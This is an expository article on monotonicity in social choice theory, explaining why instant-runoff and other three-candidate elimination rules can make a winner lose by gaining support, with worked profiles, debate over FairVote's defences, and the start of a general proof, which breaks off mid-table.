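# Monotonicity in voting, and why three-candidate elimination methods violate it

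## What monotonicity asks of a voting method

A voting method satisfies monotonicity if a winning candidate can never become a loser because some voters rank that candidate higher and change nothing else. Most voting methods satisfy this criterion. The best-known exceptions eliminate candidates in stages, and include instant-runoff voting (IRV) and the two-round election. IRV drops the candidate with the fewest first preferences and passes those ballots on to the voters' next choices, while the two-round election ends in a runoff between the top two. Felsenthal and Nurmi, in *Monotonicity violations by Borda's elimination and Nanson's rules*, count 40 countries that choose their presidents by plurality with a runoff, including France and Brazil.

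Monotonicity is a topic in social choice theory, the study of rules that turn individual preferences into a group decision. In *Closeness Matters*, Miller (2012) traces the discovery that runoffs can violate monotonicity to a 1973 paper by Smith. An elimination method can violate it only with three or more candidates, because with two the majority decides before anyone is eliminated.

### Rankings, majorities and cycles

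A strict ranking is a ballot that orders all the candidates with no ties. Three candidates allow six such ballots, and ABC stands for the one with A first, B second and C third. The full collection of ballots in an election is its profile. Here is a profile of 21 voters:

| Ballot | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A pairwise comparison ignores the third candidate and counts which of the other two ranks higher on each ballot. A ranks above B on 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 ballots and below B on 10, so a majority prefers A to B. A also beats C, and C beats B, each by 11 to 10. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, the candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival. The term is named after Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French theorist who argued that such a candidate should be elected.

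Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters cast the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a majority cycle, and it can occur even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Under the impartial anonymous culture, which assumes that every possible count of the six ballot types is equally likely, 93.75% of three-candidate profiles do have a Condorcet winner, according to a result that Felsenthal and Nurmi cite.

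### Scores and elimination

Positional methods give candidates points for their places on each ballot. With three candidates, the points can always be written as (1, *s*, 0) for first, second and third place, where *s* is a number from 0 to 1. Plurality has *s* = 0, so it counts only first places. The Borda count has *s* = 1/2. Anti-plurality has *s* = 1, so it elects the candidate with the fewest last places.

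In the 21-voter profile, A has 7 first places and 8 second places, so A's score is 7 + 8*s*. B's score is 9 + 2*s*, and C's is 5 + 11*s*.

| | Plurality (*s* = 0) | Borda (*s* = 1/2) | Anti-plurality (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| C | 5 | 10.5 | 16 |

The same ballots elect B, A or C depending on *s*, the value of a second place. B wins when *s* is below 1/3, A wins when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C wins when it is above 2/3.

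Lowest-score elimination uses the scores only to remove the candidate with the lowest score, and a majority then chooses between the remaining two. With plurality scores, C drops out with 5 first places. Four of C's voters prefer A and one prefers B, so A wins the final by 11 to 10. Elimination by plurality score is IRV, and with three candidates and fixed ballots it gives the same result as a top-two runoff. With Borda scores, B drops out and A beats C. In this profile A wins the final at every value of *s*, since a Condorcet winner beats any opponent in the final. A Condorcet winner can lose only if it has the lowest score in the first stage.

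Average-score elimination is stricter because it removes every candidate at or below the average score, then repeats the count with those who remain. With Borda scores this is Nanson's rule, which E. J. Nanson proposed in 1883. The average Borda score in the example above is 10.5. B is below it and C is exactly on it, so both are eliminated and A wins without a final. Felsenthal and Nurmi stress the words "equal to or lower than" because many descriptions of the rule eliminate only candidates strictly below the average, and that version can elect a different candidate when there is no Condorcet winner.

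In later elimination counts, A still refers to the original winner, B to the finalist whom A defeats, and C to the candidate eliminated first.

### The definition

Raising a candidate means moving that candidate up on some ballots without changing the order of the others. A voter who changes BCA to BAC raises A by one place, and one who changes BCA to ABC raises A by two. Changing BCA to ACB does not count, because it also swaps B and C. The set of voters must also stay the same.

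Write *f*(*P*) for the winner that a method *f* picks from a profile *P*. A second profile *P*′ comes from *P* by raising A if two things hold on every ballot:

- every candidate below A in *P* is still below A in *P*′;
- any two candidates other than A stand in the same order in *P* and *P*′.

The method is monotonic if *f*(*P*) = A always implies *f*(*P*′) = A, and likewise for every other candidate in A's place. (Where a method can return a tie, the usual version says that a candidate among the winners must stay among them.)

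Núñez and Sanver (2017), in *Revisiting the connection between the no-show paradox and monotonicity*, state the monotonicity condition for a change to a single ballot and note that this is equivalent to stating it for changes to many. If forty voters raise A, we can treat them as doing so one after another. If no single change can make A lose, the forty together cannot either. A two-place rise can likewise be treated as two one-place rises. So to prove a method monotonic, it is enough to check that a winner always survives moving up one place on one ballot.

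### One change, read in two directions

There seem to be two ways for a method to violate the criterion. In an upward failure, raising a winner makes that candidate lose. In a downward failure, lowering a loser makes that candidate win.

An upward failure occurs when A wins under *P* but loses under *P*′, which differs from *P* only in that some voters rank A higher. Reversing the change produces a downward failure, because the same voters lower A and A goes from losing to winning. A method that allows one kind of failure therefore allows the other. Miller calls them "the same phenomenon" in this sense and, following an earlier paper by Norman, calls *P* and *P*′ companion profiles.

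The equivalence holds for methods but not for individual profiles. A profile is vulnerable to upward failure if raising its winner on some ballots can make that candidate lose, and to downward failure if lowering a loser on some ballots can make that candidate win. A profile may be vulnerable to one but not the other. *P* is vulnerable to upward failure because its winner would have lost with more support, and *P*′ is vulnerable to downward failure because one of its losers would have won with less.

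Miller considers IRV profiles in which one candidate is a centrist whom no voter ranks last. Some of these profiles are vulnerable to upward failure, but none is vulnerable to downward failure. Each upward failure has a companion profile that fails downward, but here the companion lies outside the class. If C is the centrist and A and B stand on either side, the voters who matter change their ballots from BCA to ABC, which puts the centrist last. Other profiles are vulnerable in both directions, and Miller constructs one with 100 voters.

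Monotonicity is therefore a property of a voting method, not of a single election result. An election yields one profile, and a failure is a relation between that profile and another that the voters did not cast. At most, one can say that the election's profile was vulnerable to a failure. For this reason, Miller objects to defences of IRV that cite a lack of "non-monotonic election results".

### Criteria that resemble it

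Writers sometimes confuse monotonicity with several other conditions based on the idea that support should help a candidate. Four of these conditions differ from monotonicity in ways that matter for elimination methods.

**Positive responsiveness** is stronger than monotonicity because it requires extra support to break ties. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a choice between two options, where each voter favours one, favours the other, or is indifferent. If the group is tied or already favours option *x*, and one voter then moves towards *x*, positive responsiveness requires *x* to win outright. Monotonicity requires only that *x* do no worse, so a tie may remain a tie. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives the example of a rule that declares a tie unless all the voters agree. Extra support never hurts an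 option under this rule, but one more vote usually fails to break the tie. May proved that simple majority decision is the only two-option rule that always gives a definite result, treats voters alike, treats options alike and is positively responsive. With more options, the conditions no longer single out one method. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that plurality and rank-order scoring both meet them.

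**Maskin monotonicity** is far more demanding. It requires A to keep winning as long as no candidate overtakes A on any ballot, even if voters reorder the other candidates. Endriss (2019), in *Impossibility Theorems*, calls this strong monotonicity and the ordinary criterion weak monotonicity.

The three-voter cycle shows how much the stronger condition excludes. Suppose the ballots are ABC, BCA and CAB, and a method elects A. If the second voter switches from BCA to CBA, A is still last on that ballot, so Maskin monotonicity requires that A still win. But C now has two of the three first places. Had the method elected B or C from the cycle, a similar switch by one voter would have given another candidate a majority of first places. So any method that always elects a candidate whom most voters rank first must violate Maskin monotonicity. This includes plurality, IRV and every method that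 always elects the Condorcet winner. The ordinary criterion doesn't apply to any of these switches, because none of them raises the winner.

Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that, with three or more candidates, any method that always names one winner, lets every candidate win in some profile, and satisfies Maskin monotonicity is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's first choice always wins. Other methods can satisfy the condition if only some profiles are admitted. *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (2021) shows that methods that elect the Condorcet winner satisfy it when every admitted profile has one. When all profiles are admitted, almost no usable method satisfies Maskin monotonicity, whereas plurality, the Borda count and many other methods satisfy ordinary monotonicity.

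**Participation** requires that voting never gives a voter a worse result, in that voter's own view, than staying at home. A violation is known as the no-show paradox. Monotonicity does not restrict how a method's results with 20 voters relate to its results with 21, and Núñez and Sanver use this in a two-candidate example. In their example, an even number of voters decides by majority, with ties going to A, while an odd number elects A only if they are unanimous. This rule is monotonic because, for any fixed number of voters, more support for A never hurts A. But if two voters out of three prefer A, B wins, and if one of A's two supporters stays at home, the vote is tied 1 to 1 and A wins.

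That rule is contrived, but ordinary methods separate the two criteria as well. Copeland's method elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise contests, and it is monotonic. It also always elects the Condorcet winner where there is one, and Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates and at least 25 voters no such method satisfies participation. (Later work by Brandt and colleagues brought the number of voters down to 12.)

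Participation does not imply monotonicity either. Núñez and Sanver show this with a rule nobody would adopt, adapted from an example by Campbell and Kelly. It works roughly as follows. If every voter ranks C last, C wins. Otherwise, the winner is the first choice of the earliest voter on the roll who does not rank C last. A new voter either changes nothing or gets their first choice elected, so voting never hurts them. But when everyone ranks C last and C wins, a voter who moves C up to second place makes C lose.

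*The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (Holliday, 2026) defines **positive involvement** as the condition that adding a voter who ranks a winning candidate uniquely first cannot cause that candidate to lose. This is narrower than participation, which also protects new voters whose favourite was already losing.

Positive involvement is the condition most easily confused with monotonicity, since both say that a winner who gains first preferences should still win. IRV satisfies positive involvement but fails monotonicity. Suppose A wins after C is eliminated, and new voters then arrive who all rank A first. A's total goes up, while B's and C's first preferences stay the same. C is still eliminated, and A beats B by a larger margin. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) also notes that a candidate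 can be harmed under IRV by rising on an existing ballot, but not by gaining a ballot that was previously an abstention. When an existing voter moves A to the top, another candidate loses a first preference, whereas a new ballot leaves the other candidates' first preferences unchanged.

The opposite combination also occurs, and Woodall (1996), in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, found it in a method of his own. Under quota-limited trickle-down, each candidate starts with first preferences, second preferences come in gradually, then third preferences, and the first candidate to reach half the number of voters wins. Woodall's example has six candidates and 60 ballots:

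| Ballot | ABCDEF | CABDEF | BCADEF | DEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 12 | 11 | 10 | 27 |

On first and second preferences, D and E have 27 each and A has 23, so nobody reaches the quota of 30. Third preferences are then added gradually, and A reaches 30 when seven-tenths of them have been counted, just ahead of B on 29.7. If six more voters rank A first and D second, the quota rises to 33, D reaches it on first and second preferences alone, and A loses. This could not happen with a fixed set of voters, because the quota would stay at 30 and raising A would never slow the growth of A's total or speed up a rival's. A lost because of the second places on the new ballots and the higher quota, both of which the definition of raising holds constant. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) shows that Copeland's method also violates positive involvement,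 so the problem extends well beyond Woodall's invention.

### Why anyone should want it

Arrow made a form of monotonicity one of the conditions of the impossibility theorem. In Arrow (1950), *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the condition applies to society's whole ranking of the options. Suppose society prefers *x* to *y*. If *x* then rises or stays in place in each person's order, and nothing else changes, society must still prefer *x* to *y*. An option ranked above all its rivals therefore stays above them, so the condition implies monotonicity for the winner. Arrow justifies the condition on the grounds that the aim is to describe social "welfare" and not "some sort of 'illfare'". Arrow also remarks that the condition ensures that voting for an option has its usual effect of making its adoption more certain.

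The argument for monotonicity is hard to reject if one accepts that a ranking expresses support. Monotonicity is also a poor condition to drop in response to the contradiction among Arrow's conditions, because dropping it does not avoid dictatorship in the version of the theorem that Endriss proves. Dictatorship there follows from two other conditions: that an option cannot win if everyone prefers some particular rival, and that the contest between two options depends only on how voters rank those two.

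Felsenthal and Nurmi go further than Arrow. In a 2017 book, quoted in their comparison of Borda elimination and Nanson's rule, they call monotonicity failure "the most serious pathology that may afflict voting procedures" and suggest that methods open to it should perhaps be rejected. The "perhaps" is important because this is a judgement about how to weigh one defect against others, and no theorem determines those weights.

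Miller also gives practical reasons to want monotonicity. Whenever a profile is vulnerable to downward failure, some supporters of a losing candidate could have elected that candidate by ranking the candidate lower than they really do. A campaign can also make its own candidate lose by winning over the very voters whose conversion changes the opponent in the final. And a recount could find extra first preferences for the declared winner, who would then lose the office because of them. But Miller notes that every voting method gives some voters a reason to misreport their preferences, and that the incentives under plurality are surely easier to spot than those under IRV.

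FairVote, an American group that campaigns for IRV, argues in *Monotonicity and IRV* that monotonicity matters much less than other criteria that IRV satisfies, such as later-no-harm, under which adding a lower choice to a ballot never hurts the candidates already on it. Woodall proved that IRV's properties form a maximal set among those he studied, so no method can keep them all and also be monotonic. For single-seat elections counted by computer, he nonetheless recommended a method that gives up later-no-harm and gains five properties that IRV lacks.

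## How an instant-runoff winner can lose by gaining support

Miller's 100-voter profile, which is vulnerable in both directions, contains only three kinds of ballot:

| Ballot | ABC | BCA | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 32 | 38 | 30 |

Nobody has a majority of first preferences, so C, who has the fewest, drops out. All 30 of C's voters rank A second, so A beats B by 62 to 38.

Now suppose 9 of the BCA voters move A from last to first and vote ABC instead. A now has 41 first preferences, C still has 30, and B has fallen to 29. This time B drops out. B's remaining voters all prefer C to A, and C wins by 59 to 41.

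The result depends on how many voters A wins over:

| BCA voters who switch to ABC | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 38 | 30 | A beats B, 62 to 38 |
| 7 | 39 | 31 | 30 | A beats B, 69 to 31 |
| 9 | 41 | 29 | 30 | C beats A, 59 to 41 |
| 17 | 49 | 21 | 30 | C beats A, 51 to 49 |
| 19 | 51 | 19 | 30 | A has a majority at once |

A loses if anywhere from 9 to 17 of B's voters switch to A. With 8 switches, B and C tie for last place, and with 18, A and C tie in the final. If the voters switched one at a time, A would go from winning to losing and back to winning.

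The original profile is also vulnerable to downward failure. If 3 of the BCA voters switch to CBA, B has 35 first preferences, C has 33 and A has 32. A drops out, all of A's ballots pass to B, and B beats C by 67 to 33, so losing 3 first preferences has made B the winner. B also wins if 4 or 5 voters switch. With 6, A and B tie for last place, and with 7 or more, B drops out and C wins.

Both failures are possible here because the majorities form a cycle: A beats B by 62 to 38, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 68 to 32. The first elimination therefore determines the winner. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, explains the mechanism by where the winner's votes come from. A relies on ballots transferred from C, so A needs C to be eliminated first, and any change that eliminates B instead can make A lose.

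In *Single Transferable Vote*, Doron and Kronick (1977) pointed out that Smith's 1973 finding about runoffs also applies to the single transferable vote, the multi-seat version of IRV. Their example, reproduced in Gallagher's *Monotonicity and non-monotonicity at PR-STV elections* (2013), has only 17 voters: 6 vote ABC, 6 BCA and 5 CAB. C drops out and A wins by 11 to 6. But if two of B's voters move A to the top of their ballots, B drops out and C wins by 9 to 8. Doron and Kronick thought most people would find such a method "rather absurd, even perverse". They imagined an election-night report that a Mr O'Grady had lost, but would have won if 5,000 of his supporters had ranked him second instead of first.

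### Which changes can do harm

Most ways of raising A are harmless. If a voter who ranks C first moves A up, C's first preferences stay the same or fall, so C still drops out, and A does at least as well against B as before. If a voter changes BCA to BAC, first preferences and the contest between A and B stay the same.

The remaining ballots are those on which A takes first place from B. They lower B's total without lowering C's, so enough of them will put B in last place and leave A to face C, the harder opponent. These changes are more dangerous to A when they come from voters who ranked A second (BAC) than from voters who ranked A last (BCA). A BAC ballot would have counted for A against C anyway, so A gains nothing in that final by moving to the top. A BCA ballot would have counted for C. When it becomes ABC, C loses a vote in the final and A gains one, which partly makes up for the harder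 opponent.

### Why C needs more than a quarter

Let *n* be the number of voters, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the candidates' first preferences. A is the winner and C drops out first. If *k* voters move A to the top at B's expense, A can lose only if two things hold:

- B falls below C, so *b* − *k* < *c*, which means *k* > *b* − *c*;
- A is still short of a majority, so *a* + *k* < *n*/2, which means *k* < *n*/2 − *a*.

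There is room for such a *k* only if *b* − *c* < *n*/2 − *a*. Since *a* = *n* − *b* − *c*, the right-hand side equals *b* + *c* − *n*/2. Cancelling *b* leaves −*c* < *c* − *n*/2, and so *c* > *n*/4. (This ignores ties and rounding, which matter only in small or extremely close elections.)

C must also beat A in the new final. Raising A can never help C against A, so C must already beat A in the original profile. In Miller's notation, with the letters changed to match those used here, *c* plus the number of BCA ballots must exceed *a* plus the number of BAC ballots.

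These two conditions are also sufficient. Suppose the BAC voters switch first. Their ballots count for A against C either way, so if there are enough of them to push B below C, C wins the new final by the same margin as in their original head-to-head contest. If there are too few, some BCA voters must switch as well. Once B falls just below C, all of B's remaining ballots are BCA, and there are almost as many of them as C has first preferences. When B is eliminated, they all go to C, who finishes with about 2*c* votes, which is more than half because *c* is more than a quarter of *n*.

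An IRV profile is vulnerable to upward failure exactly when the candidate eliminated first has more than a quarter of the first preferences and beats the winner head to head. Because that candidate is in last place, the other two must also have more than a quarter each, so none can have half. This threshold applies to elimination by first preferences, and methods that use other scoring weights have different conditions.

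A Condorcet winner who wins under IRV is safe from upward failure, since C cannot beat that candidate. Morton, who derives equivalent conditions, notes that a vulnerable profile must either contain a majority cycle or have C as its Condorcet winner. In the second case, IRV eliminates C on the original ballots even though majorities prefer C to each finalist.

The conditions also restrict the number of converts, which must lie between *b* − *c* and *n*/2 − *a*. The distance between those limits is 2*c* − *n*/2. It is 10 in Miller's profile, which leaves nine possible whole numbers, and 1.5 in Doron and Kronick's, where exactly two voters must convert. If some of B's voters rank A second, the mix of converts matters too, because the BCA converts and all the BAC voters, converted or not, must together be fewer than *n*/2 − *a*, or A will win the final against C.

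### The conditions for downward failure

In a downward failure, the loser who benefits is always B. C cannot benefit from being lowered, because C would still have the fewest first preferences. B already reaches the final but loses it to A, so B can win only if A is eliminated first and C reaches the final instead.

Suppose *k* voters who rank B first put C first instead. C must overtake A, so *k* > *a* − *c*. B must stay ahead of A, so *k* < *b* − *a*. Both are possible only if 2*a* < *b* + *c*, which is the same as *a* < *n*/3. The switchers must come from the BCA ballots, because lowering B on a BAC ballot puts A first. Finally, B must beat C. If just enough voters switch, C has about *a* first preferences, and the ACB ballots pass to C when A drops out. A profile is therefore vulnerable to downward failure exactly when three conditions hold:

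- A has less than a third of the first preferences;
- the BCA ballots outnumber A's lead over C in first preferences;
- A's first preferences plus the ACB ballots come to less than half of *n*.

In the 100-voter example A has 32 first preferences, there are 38 BCA ballots against a lead of 2, and nobody votes ACB.

Morton's version lets any of B's voters move to C, so it leaves out the second condition. If a BAC voter puts C first, C passes A as well as B, so the change does more than lower B. Morton's version therefore counts some profiles that the strict definition excludes because too few of B's voters prefer C to A.

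Because A has less than a third of first preferences, B must have led in the first round, and A must have overtaken B with votes from C. Downward failure can therefore occur only when the first-round leader loses. It does not require such a close three-way contest, though, because with A below a third and B below a half, C needs only just over a sixth. Miller shows that if the first-round leader is also the Condorcet winner, neither upward nor downward failure can occur.

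### Centrists and similar candidates

Preferences are single-peaked when the candidates can be placed on a line and each voter prefers those closer to the voter's own position. With three candidates, this means that nobody ranks the centrist last. Voters who rank one outer candidate first therefore prefer the centrist to the other outer candidate, so an outer candidate can beat the centrist head-to-head only with a majority of first preferences. No profile with a majority winner is vulnerable, so the centrist is the Condorcet winner in any profile that might be vulnerable.

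The conditions are much simpler for single-peaked profiles. In an upward failure, B loses to A and A loses to C, so only C can be the centrist. Such a profile is vulnerable to upward failure exactly when the centrist drops out first with more than a quarter of the first preferences.

Gallagher gives an example of this kind for a two-round election. A centre-left candidate has 39 votes, a far-right candidate 31 and a centre-right candidate 30. The centre-right candidate drops out, and the centre-left one wins the second round by 54 to 46. If the centre-left candidate instead takes two votes from the far-right one, the first-round totals are 41, 29 and 30. The far-right candidate then drops out, and the centre-right candidate beats the centre-left one by 59 to 41.

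The conditions also explain why single-peaked profiles are never vulnerable to downward failure. Such a failure requires A to beat B and B to beat C, so neither B nor C can be the Condorcet winner. If A is the centrist, nobody ranks A last, so there are no BCA ballots to change. *The likelihood of monotonicity paradoxes in run-off elections* (Lepelley, Chantreuil and Berg, 1996) had already proved this.

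Miller finds a similar pattern when two candidates appeal to the same voters and nobody ranks the third candidate second. Under plurality, the two similar candidates can split a majority between them and let the third win. IRV prevents this because at least one of the pair reaches the final round, and one of them wins it. But the profile is vulnerable to upward failure if the similar candidate with fewer first preferences has more than a quarter of all first preferences and would beat the other head to head. Downward failure is again impossible.

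### Does the extra support cause the loss?

FairVote disputes that the added support causes the defeat in these cases. In its example, 39 voters rank the candidates ABC, 35 rank them BCA and 26 rank them CAB, and A wins. If ten of B's voters switch to A, B is eliminated and C beats A by 51 to 49. (With nine switching, B and C would tie for last place, and with eleven, A and C would tie in the final.) FairVote attributes A's loss to B's decline, which gave A a stronger opponent, and argues that the result would have been the same if the ten voters had switched to a fourth candidate or not voted.

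Miller's profile allows us to test this by separating the two halves of the change:

| Change | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 new voters arrive and vote ABC | 41 | 38 | 30 | A beats B, 71 to 38 |
| 9 BCA voters stay at home | 32 | 29 | 30 | C beats A, 59 to 32 |
| 9 BCA voters switch to ABC | 41 | 29 | 30 | C beats A, 59 to 41 |

FairVote is right about the mechanism. New supporters increase A's winning margin. B losing nine votes is enough to make A lose, and adding those nine votes to A's total only narrows the defeat.

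Even so, IRV violates the criterion. FairVote itself uses the standard definition, which concerns existing ballots, and A can gain first place on one of those only if another candidate loses it. When that candidate is B, the change both helps and harms A, and the harm can be larger. B's voters could also have defeated A by staying home, but raising A was still enough to cause the defeat.

FairVote also says that IRV "is indeed monotonic" when additional voters rank A first. This property is positive involvement rather than monotonicity, and the guarantee is fairly narrow. McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, note that the multi-seat single transferable vote lacks it. They also show that under IRV new voters can elect a candidate by ranking that candidate last. Three new CAB voters can do this in Miller's profile. They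 raise C's total to 33, so A is eliminated with 32, and B beats C by 70 to 33. The winner changes from A, the new voters' second choice, to B, their last.

Woodall's *Monotonicity* gives an example in which officials are about to declare *a* the winner when they find that two ballots in the *bca* pile really say *abc*. The correction leaves *b* with the fewest first preferences, so *b* is eliminated and *c* wins. It is harder to dismiss *a*'s gain as irrelevant here because nobody changed their mind or stayed at home. The only change was that officials correctly counted two votes for *a*.

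Another of FairVote's complaints is that the example is unrealistic, because ten voters must skip their second choice and move to their last. That is true of a profile in which all of B's voters rank A last, but vulnerable profiles need not look like that. Lepelley and colleagues give one with all six kinds of ballot:

| Ballot | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 27 | 5 | 11 | 27 | 20 | 10 |

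As in Miller's example, A has 32 first preferences, B has 38 and C has 30. C is eliminated, and A beats B by 52 to 48. If 9 of the 11 BAC voters move A from second place to first, B is eliminated instead, and C beats A by 57 to 43.

*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) offers a different defence, accepting the violation and giving a reason for it. IRV lets supporters of a minor candidate help choose between the two major ones, but it does not let supporters of a major candidate help choose between the other two. If one thinks that is right, some violations are unavoidable, because a change in votes can turn a major candidate into a minor one, or the reverse. In Miller's original count, C is the minor candidate and the second choices of C's voters decide the election. The 38 people who rank B first all prefer C to A, but IRV never counts that preference because B reaches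 the final. After nine of them switch, B becomes the minor candidate and the second choices of the other 29 count. This is a more substantial reply than FairVote's, but it depends on accepting that a lead of a few first preferences should determine whose second choices count.

### Would voters do it on purpose?

Lepelley and colleagues ask whether voters would have a reason to make the changes that produce a failure. For downward failure under IRV, they always do. B can win only by losing first preferences, so the voters who lower B had ranked B first. They prefer B to A, and the change elects B.

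Whether voters benefit from causing an upward failure depends on who switches. BCA voters who raise A help elect C, whom they prefer to A, but BAC voters who do so help elect their last choice. In the six-ballot profile above, the BCA voters cannot produce the failure alone. B must lose at least 9 first preferences, but if 7 or more BCA voters move to A, A will at least tie with C in the final. At least 3 BAC voters would therefore have to switch too, against their own interests. BCA voters can produce the failure alone only when there are fewer than 2*c* − *n*/2 BAC ballots. Here that limit is 10, and there are 11 BAC ballots.

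BCA voters who can elect C through an upward failure can more simply put C first, which Nagel (2013), in *Comments on Ornstein and Norman*, calls "more directly and less paradoxically" in their interest. In Miller's profile, it takes nine of them to elect C by voting for A but only seven by voting for C, and the second way gives C a larger margin. Upward failure therefore makes most sense as an accident that follows a real change of opinion, while downward failure is the more useful tactic.

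*What is wrong with IRV?* calls this kind of tactical voting Pushover. B's supporters help a weak opponent into the final because B can beat that opponent. Nagel, who defends IRV, regards tactical use of upward failure as harmless on the grounds that it elects the Condorcet winner. That is correct when C is the Condorcet winner, but Miller's profile has no Condorcet winner at all. Nagel accepts that tactical use of downward failure can prevent a Condorcet winner from being elected. Here is a profile where it does:

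| Ballot | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 25 | 5 | 35 | 10 | 22 | 3 |

Head to head, A beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 65 to 35. C is eliminated first, and A wins. If 6 of the 10 voters who rank the candidates B, C, A put C first instead, A has 30 first preferences, C has 31 and B has 39. A is then eliminated, and B beats C by 64 to 36. The six voters have changed the winner from A to B, although a majority still prefers A to B. Nagel's remaining defence is that IRV never elects a candidate who would lose to both rivals head to head, whereas plurality can.

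To use the tactic, B's supporters must expect A to beat B, which depends on the second choices of C's voters, and know that B would beat C, which depends on the second choices of A's voters. They also need accurate estimates of all three first-preference totals. In an electorate of 100,000 with the same shares as Miller's profile, more than 2,000 but fewer than 6,000 of B's 38,000 voters would have to switch, and they would have to organise themselves to stay within that range. If a poll underestimated C by a few percentage points, they might switch when C was going to survive anyway.

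Lepelley and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to voters who are "rational and perfectly informed". FairVote considers the tactic far-fetched because voters are unlikely to have such information, and because B will be eliminated if too many take part. Gallagher quotes Bowler and Grofman making a similar point, that the calculations under the single transferable vote are so difficult that voters may as well be sincere. *What is wrong with IRV?* concludes that vulnerable profiles are not rare but are "hard to predict and risky to exploit", and *Anomalies of Instant Runoff Voting* treats the problem as a minor nuisance.

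The risk is less simple than FairVote suggests. The voters who can use this tactic rank A last. If A would win a sincere vote, the tactic cannot give them a worse result, even if it fails. In Miller's profile, for example, C wins if too many of them switch, and they still prefer C to A. The tactic can hurt them only if they have misread the election and B or C would have won without it. So the main obstacle is poor information, which better polling would improve.

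Two-round elections are easier to exploit, as FairVote notes, because voters can return to their favourite in the second round. Exploitation is easier still in small electorates with successive ballots. In the second ballot for the leadership of the British Conservative Party in 2005, members of parliament gave David Cameron 90 votes, David Davis 57 and Liam Fox 51. The top two went forward to a vote of the party's members. Gallagher reports a rumour that some of Cameron's supporters were voting for Fox, whom they thought the weaker opponent, and calculates that seven of them could have put Fox ahead of Davis. We don't know whether any of them did this, but these voters knew the earlier totals and could easily talk to one another.

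Nagel comes close to treating the difficulty of exploiting these failures deliberately as settling the matter for large elections, and says of failures that nobody can detect, "Ignorance is bliss." Campaigners for score voting disagree. In notes on a copy of FairVote's page, they argue that the real harm falls on sincere voters, who may help to elect the candidate they rank last. This happens to the nine BCA voters in Miller's profile. They put A last and A wins, but A would have lost if they had put A first. Gallagher makes a related point by imagining a counting machine that altered votes at random. Nobody could exploit it, but voters would still object.

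## The proof for every lowest-score elimination rule with three candidates

IRV gives second places no weight when it decides whom to eliminate, so one might hope to cure its failures by changing the points. Borda points do not cure them, however, and neither do anti-plurality points or any other value of *s*. Smith established in 1973 that eliminating candidates by points violates monotonicity, and Keskin, Sanver and Tosunlu (2022), in *Monotonicity violations under plurality with a runoff*, state the result for all scoring elimination rules. With three candidates it takes this form:

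> Suppose each voter strictly ranks three candidates, giving 1 point to the first, *s* points to the second, and 0 to the third. The candidate with the lowest score is eliminated, and a majority then chooses between the other two. This method violates monotonicity for every *s* from 0 to 1.

Smith also found that a one-stage points method is monotonic exactly when higher places are worth at least as much as lower ones. The limits on *s* guarantee this order, so raising A can never reduce A's score or increase a rival's. Monotonicity fails only when a majority vote follows the elimination.

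One failure shows that a method is not monotonic. The theorem covers infinitely many methods, one for each value of *s*, but two small elections are enough to prove it for all of them.

### Moving A past one rival

A rises by one place when a voter swaps A with the candidate immediately above. There are four such swaps:

| Swap | A gains | B loses | C loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAC to ABC | 1 − *s* | 1 − *s* | 0 |
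| CBA to CAB | *s* | *s* | 0 |
| CAB to ACB | 1 − *s* | 0 | 1 − *s* |
| BCA to BAC | *s* | 0 | *s* |

When C drops out first and A wins, moving A past C cannot make A lose, just as under IRV. C's score cannot rise and B's stays the same, so C still drops out.

Moving A past B can make A lose. Each swap lowers B's score and leaves C's unchanged, so if B was only slightly ahead of C, enough swaps will put B in last place. A then faces C and loses if a majority prefers C to A. The swaps do not affect that majority, because no voter has changed the order of A and C.

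Changing CBA to CAB moves B from second place to third, so B loses *s* points, and the change has no effect on the elimination when *s* = 0. Changing BAC to ABC moves B from first place to second, so B loses 1 − *s* points, and the change has no effect when *s* = 1. The two losses always add up to 1, so no value of *s* makes both of them zero.

This gives a simple test. If C drops out, A beats B, and C would beat A, the profile is vulnerable to upward failure whenever

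(1 − *s*) × (number of BAC ballots) + *s* × (number of CBA ballots) > B's score − C's score.

For *s* of 1/2 or more, the converse holds (ignoring ties), so the test identifies every profile vulnerable to upward failure. Lepelley and colleagues prove the case *s* = 1, where the number of CBA ballots must exceed C's last places minus B's. For smaller *s*, A can also overtake B by rising two places. Changing BCA to ABC takes 1 − *s* points from B and *s* points from C, so it moves B towards last place only when *s* is below 1/2.

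Miller's 100-voter example uses this two-place rise. The rise also moves votes from C to A in the new final, so A wins again if too many voters switch. In an example from Keskin and colleagues with 42 ABC, 27 BCA and 24 CAB ballots, A loses only if exactly four BCA voters switch to ABC. Moving A only past B avoids this problem, because C's majority over A stays the same however many voters do it.

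### An election for every *s* below 2/3

In the first election there are 27 voters, and three of them change their ballots from BAC to ABC:

| Ballot | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| After | 11 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The scores depend on *s* as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 11*s* | 13 + 8*s* |
| B | 9 + 8*s* | 6 + 11*s* |
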